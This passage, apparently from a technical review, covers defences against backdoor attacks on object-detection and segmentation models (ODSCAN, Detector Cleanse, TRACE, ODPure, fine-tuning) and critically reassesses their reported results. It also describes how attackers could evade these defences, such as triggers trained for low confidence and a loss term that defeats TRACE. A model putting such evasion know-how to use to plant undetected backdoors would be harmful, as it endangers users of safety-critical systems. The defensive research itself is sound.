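Large-scale relabelling is easier to notice. In *AutoDetect*, relabelling 40 per cent of the vehicle images gave the attack a success rate of 52 per cent against YOLOv3, but the detector's F1 score on clean images, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94 to 72 per cent. The paper points out that a test on correctly labelled images would reveal such a drop.

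### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Someone who downloads a finished detector has no training data to check. Trigger inversion tests the model instead, searching for a small pattern that causes wrong outputs when added to clean pictures. For a classifier, the scanner picks a target class and adjusts the pixels of a patch until the model assigns that class to nearly every image. If a very small patch is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

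For a detector, the scanner also has to search for the trigger's position and the box it affects. A 300 × 300 pixel image contains about two billion possible rectangles, so choosing one for the trigger and one for the resulting box gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ combinations for every target class. Cheng, Shen and colleagues narrow the search in *ODSCAN* (2024) using three observations.

The trigger usually has to be near its victim, so the scanner can ignore distant positions. The detector's own candidate boxes, 8,732 of them in an SSD, already cover the image well. In a test with 100 random boxes, most had a candidate with an IoU above 0.5. An attack that moves a car's box changes the class of two candidates. The candidate on the car becomes background, and a background candidate beside it becomes "car". The scanner can therefore search only for changes of class, which also identify the affected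 boxes.

It starts by putting random patches on or near objects and noting which wrong classes gain the most probability. This works because poisoning brings the victim and target classes closer together inside the model. The scanner keeps the five most promising pairs of classes. For each pair, it optimises a patch against all the candidates near the victim, and after 20 rounds it switches to a weighted loss:

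$$\text{Loss} = \sum_i B_i \, p_i(t) \, \ell(p_i, t)$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the predicted probability of the target class $t$ for candidate $i$, and $\ell$ is the classification loss. When the victim is an object, $B_i$ is 1 for candidates that overlap it well and −1 for the rest. Candidates that already have a higher probability of "bus" count for more, so the search concentrates on boxes that the trigger can change.

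Clean detectors also have weak spots, and a patch that exploits one can fool them more than half of the time. The scanner therefore reports a backdoor only if the reconstructed patch works on at least 60 per cent of images, with an average confidence of at least 0.8.

The researchers tested it on models from the two object-detection rounds of TrojAI, the US competition for backdoor scanners.

| Effect of the backdoor | Models with this backdoor | Found |
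|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 52 | 50 |
| Disappearance | 47 | 44 |
| Generation | 16 | 14 |
| Mislocalisation | 15 | 15 |

These figures somewhat overstate the scanner's accuracy, because the researchers chose the two thresholds by running it on the competition's training models. Fifteen backdoors is also a small sample. A scanner that finds only 82 per cent of such backdoors would find all fifteen about one time in twenty. The score on models the researchers couldn't see is better evidence. In the 2023 round, which introduced moved boxes, Cheng and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.926, and the next team had 0.763.

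A scan took about seven minutes in the 2023 round, compared with an average of about 50 hours for older scanners that try every pair of classes. It needs the model's weights and around 20 clean images per class. Django, published in 2023 by largely the same team, also reconstructs triggers and needs the weights, so neither method works for a customer who can only send images to an online service.

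The scanner looks for small patches, about 6 per cent of the image's width, so it wasn't built to find a T-shirt that covers a person's chest or a faint pattern over the whole image. When the researchers doubled the width it searched for, its accuracy on 24 models fell from 92 per cent to 67, and doubling the width again lowered it to 62. The scanner still identified at least 95 per cent of models in tests where the trigger was two traffic signs appearing together. Those tests used artificial street scenes and covered misclassification and generation, but not disappearance or a spatial relation such as a person under an umbrella.

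An attacker who knows about the confidence threshold could also exploit it. Cheng and colleagues trained backdoors that deliberately gave the wrong class a low confidence, and the reconstructed triggers then reached an average confidence of 0.50 to 0.73. They count this as a success for the scanner, because the figure for a clean model was 0.002. But the scanner's normal rule requires 0.8, so it would have passed all three models as clean. Lowering the threshold would bring more false alarms, since patches reconstructed from clean models in another of their experiments had an average confidence of 0.8.

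### Entropy and the first test-time defence

The remaining defences do not change the model but examine each image as it arrives. Chan and colleagues published one of these, Detector Cleanse, in 2022 alongside their four attacks. It adapts STRIP, a defence for classifiers that blends other content into an image and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously steady.

Detector Cleanse takes each box that the detector reports and blends in pieces of 100 clean objects, one at a time. It then computes the entropy of the class probabilities,

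$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is zero when the detector is certain of one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a box that is 97 per cent "person" and 3 per cent "car" has an entropy of 0.13, and an even split between the two has 0.69. Blending should make the detector less sure about a real object. A "person" box that exists only because of a trigger tends to stay a "person" box, so its entropy is low. A disappearance trigger weakens the true class, so the entropy is unusually high. The defence flags an image if the average for any box is outside $m \pm \Delta$, where the user estimates both numbers from clean objects.

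Chan and colleagues tested the method on a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC, using 500 clean and 500 poisoned images for each attack. With $\Delta$ set to 0.3, the method correctly classified images as clean or poisoned 91.0 per cent of the time for generation, 88.6 for regional misclassification, 87.3 for disappearance and 82.6 for global misclassification.

The paper's error rates make the defence look better than it is. For disappearance attacks, the paper reports 7.7 per cent for missed poison and 5.0 per cent for false alarms. These figures and the accuracy add up to exactly 100, so they must be shares of all 1,000 images. The defence missed 15.4 per cent of the 500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the clean ones. At that rate, it would raise about three false alarms a second on clean images from a camera that takes 30 pictures a second.

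The defence presumably works against disappearance attacks only when a weak box remains, because if the trigger suppresses the box completely, there is nothing left to blend.

### TRACE: changing the background and the foreground

In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) handle hidden objects separately. Their defence, TRACE, relies on the fact that a detector's confidence in a real object depends partly on the surroundings. A car is easier to recognise on a road than in a volcanic crater. Confidence in a trigger barely changes with the scene, because the attacker put the trigger into many different training images. TRACE faintly blends 30 unrelated backgrounds into the image, measures how much the confidence of each box varies, and treats very steady boxes as suspicious.

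Stop signs are steady too, since they all look alike. TRACE therefore compares the steady objects with a reference picture of their class and ignores close matches. It then puts the stop signs to use, pasting them at random positions over 50 rounds. On a clean image, the detector finds them almost anywhere. Near a disappearance trigger, they vanish along with everything else. When one lands directly on the trigger it reappears, because it has covered the trigger up. The final score is

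$$\text{score}(x) = \sigma(V_{\text{foreground}}) - \sigma(V_{\text{background}}),$$

where each $V$ is a variance and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. An invented object lowers the second term and a hidden one raises the first, so a single threshold can cover both goals.

The researchers tested seven attacks on YOLOv5, DETR and Faster R-CNN, using 42 backdoored models. TRACE's average AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, depending on the detector and dataset, compared with 0.63 to 0.66 for Detector Cleanse. TRACE needs no access to the weights or the training data, but it runs the detector about 80 extra times per image. It did worst against an annotation-only attack in which two ordinary objects form the trigger, where its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85. According to *Supplementary Material for "Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models"*, the researchers used only attacks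 with a success rate above 90 per cent, so the results provide little evidence about weaker backdoors.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to defeat TRACE, their own defence. An attacker who controls training can add a loss term that makes images with and without the trigger behave alike under TRACE's changes. The team concludes that this fails because it weakens the backdoor too much, but their disappearance results suggest otherwise. At one setting, the attack still hid 75 per cent of objects while TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.58. That would be enough for an attacker who wants to get past a camera most of the time, though not for one who needs every object hidden.

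### ODPure: cleaning the image

Flagging a picture doesn't help a car that has to act on it. Zeng and colleagues therefore try to destroy the trigger and keep the rest of the scene usable. ODPure, from September 2026, makes 45 damaged copies of each image, using 15 kinds of damage (such as blur, noise and artificial snow) at three strengths. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, repairs each copy. The detector then processes all 45, and ODPure groups boxes of the same class that lie close together. The distance between two boxes is

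$$D = (1 - \text{IoU}) + d_{\text{centre}},$$

with the distance between their centres scaled to the size of the image. Groups form from boxes no more than 0.5 apart, and a dense group of about ten is enough for ODPure to accept an object. It then reports the group's most confident box.

Without the repair step, a disappearance attack on YOLOv5 still worked 94.5 per cent of the time on COCO, compared with 25.4 per cent with the full method. The table gives attack success rates on COCO, in per cent, before and after ODPure, for a chessboard trigger and a plain white one.

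| Attack | Chessboard, YOLOv5 | Chessboard, Faster R-CNN | White, YOLOv5 | White, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 94.6 → 1.5 | 91.9 → 16.3 | 95.0 → 62.3 | 91.1 → 70.9 |
| Disappearance | 99.9 → 25.4 | 81.7 → 28.0 | 96.1 → 56.4 | 86.6 → 38.5 |
| Generation | 99.8 → 0.0 | 95.4 → 0.0 | 88.2 → 57.0 | 92.6 → 51.2 |

Blur and noise hardly change a plain white square, and the diffusion model may treat what remains as part of the scene. The paper's main text reports a reduction of over 60 per cent for white triggers, but the reductions in its results range from 22 to about 56 per cent. This is a serious weakness because plain patches are common. Luo and colleagues used a white one, and *BadDet+* used solid blue squares.

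ODPure groups each class's boxes separately, so it could also bring back the double detections that *BadDet+* found in older attacks. If the trigger survives in 15 of the 45 copies, the "bus" boxes from those copies can form one group and the "car" boxes from the other 30 can form another, and ODPure would report both.

Cleaning one image takes about 15 seconds on a single graphics card, which is too slow for live use. Zeng and colleagues suggest cleaning datasets as one application, which would take about 20 days on one card for COCO's 118,000 training images.

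### Which goals the tests covered

Moved and resized boxes are missing from nearly all of these experiments.

| Defence | Changed class | Hidden object | Invented object | Moved or resized box | Annotation-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoDetect* | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *ODSCAN* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moved only | Yes |
| Detector Cleanse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only in the TRACE tests |
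| TRACE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ODPure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The designs of the test-time defences suggest how they would handle the *ShrinkBox* attack, which shrinks a car's box to make the car look farther away. The class is still "car", so the prediction's entropy should be ordinary and Detector Cleanse would probably not flag the image. The shrunken box of a car 20 metres away has the same centre as the true box and an IoU of 0.64 with it, so ODPure would calculate a distance of 0.36 between them, group them together and report whichever had the higher confidence. TRACE also measures confidence, not size, though it might detect the attack if the shrunken box's confidence happened to be unusually steady.

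### Did the classifier defences get a fair test?

Several of these papers argue that defences for classifiers fail on detectors. In almost every case, the researchers who adapted the classifier defence were also proposing a new one.

Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP to object detection by averaging the entropy over all the boxes in an image. When they allowed 5 per cent false alarms, it missed at least 30 per cent of the poisoned images. If a trigger changes only one object out of seven, averaging in the six normal boxes dilutes the signal. TRACE avoids this in its background test by using the steadiest box in the image, which might have helped STRIP too. The version of STRIP in the TRACE tests also averages over all boxes. According to the supplement, it blends in random noise, whereas Chan and colleagues describe the original STRIP as requiring clean images.

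Detector Cleanse had a similar disadvantage in the TRACE tests. Its code isn't public, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. They didn't test it with Faster R-CNN on VOC, the only combination for which Chan and colleagues had reported results. They also object that Detector Cleanse requires full knowledge of the attack, but Chan and colleagues describe a single rule for all four attacks. Still, its scores were low for every detector. Poor tuning of the threshold $\Delta$ can't explain this, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

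Another classifier defence, SCALE-UP, looks for predictions that stay the same when all pixel values are multiplied. Against the annotation-only attack on DETR, its AUROC on COCO was 0.28, well below chance. Reversing its rule would have given 0.72, close to TRACE's 0.76, but a defender wouldn't know in advance to reverse it for this attack. This uncertainty supports the general argument about many goals better than the low score does.

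Cheng and colleagues gave each older inversion method the threshold that suited it best, but accuracy was still only 56 to 62 per cent on sets where about half of the models were clean. TrojAI is a more independent check, because each team tuned its own scanner. In the 2022 round, which had only misclassification and disappearance attacks, another team scored 0.963 and *ODSCAN* scored 0.951. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the winner combined inversion with a classifier trained on the weights of many clean and backdoored models. In the harder 2023 round, the best score by another team was 0.763. Older ideas can evidently work on detectors when the attacks have few possible goals and the models are similar.

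ZIP, the classifier defence in Zeng and colleagues' comparison, also cleans images with a diffusion model. It reduced the success rate of the misclassification attack on YOLOv5 from 94.6 to 2.8 per cent, but it damaged the other objects in the picture, so mAP was only 30.6 per cent, compared with 52.0 for ODPure.

The new defences borrow heavily from classification. Detector Cleanse draws on STRIP, *ODSCAN* on trigger inversion, and ODPure on TeCo, which applies the same 15 kinds of damage. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the papers make, namely that a classifier defence will miss most of these attacks if it treats a detector's output as one averaged prediction, but its underlying idea may work once it examines boxes one at a time.

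### Retraining a suspicious model

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest repair, and its effect depends on the attack's goal. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, it removed most of the misclassification backdoor but left object generation almost untouched. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with SSD and Faster R-CNN on artificial traffic signs, ordinary fine-tuning removed a backdoor that moved boxes but failed against both misclassification and generation. The misclassification results may differ because Chan and colleagues fine-tuned on a different dataset from the one used for training, which would change the model more than fine-tuning on similar pictures.

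A reconstructed trigger makes the repair more precise. Cheng and colleagues put the triggers their scanner had found onto clean images, kept the correct boxes and classes, and fine-tuned the model on these images. This taught the detector to ignore the triggers. The success rate fell to almost zero for all three attacks, with little loss of mAP. However, the repair can only be as good as the reconstruction, and they didn't test disappearance attacks.

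Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, on the theory that a backdoor uses them. Chan and colleagues rejected it without testing it on their attacks. They argued that it takes a lot of computation, can lower a detector's mAP, and requires triggered images to check whether it worked. In the closest experiment, Koda and Morikawa's watermark survived moderate pruning.

### Defending segmentation models

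A scanner for segmentation models would have to consider many pairs of source and target classes (342 for a model with 19 classes), though it would not have to guess boxes. A trigger may also affect only the object it touches.

*Poisoning the Pixels* tested six existing defences against its BADSEG attacks. The methods that try to separate poisoned from clean examples scored close to chance. As with detectors, the researchers had adapted the defences themselves, so other versions of the same ideas might still work on label maps.

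The fine-tuning result is more convincing because fine-tuning needs much less adaptation. When the researchers fine-tuned a poisoned model on 10 per cent clean data, attack success fell from about 94 to about 50 per cent. The drop was larger than Chan and colleagues saw for disappearance attacks on detectors, but the two experiments used different data and counted different things.

The segmentation figure counts pixels, so it doesn't show how many cars the repaired model still misses completely. The owner of a suspicious model can't repeat the measurement without the trigger. The score on clean images is little help in judging the repair, because it was nearly normal beforehand.
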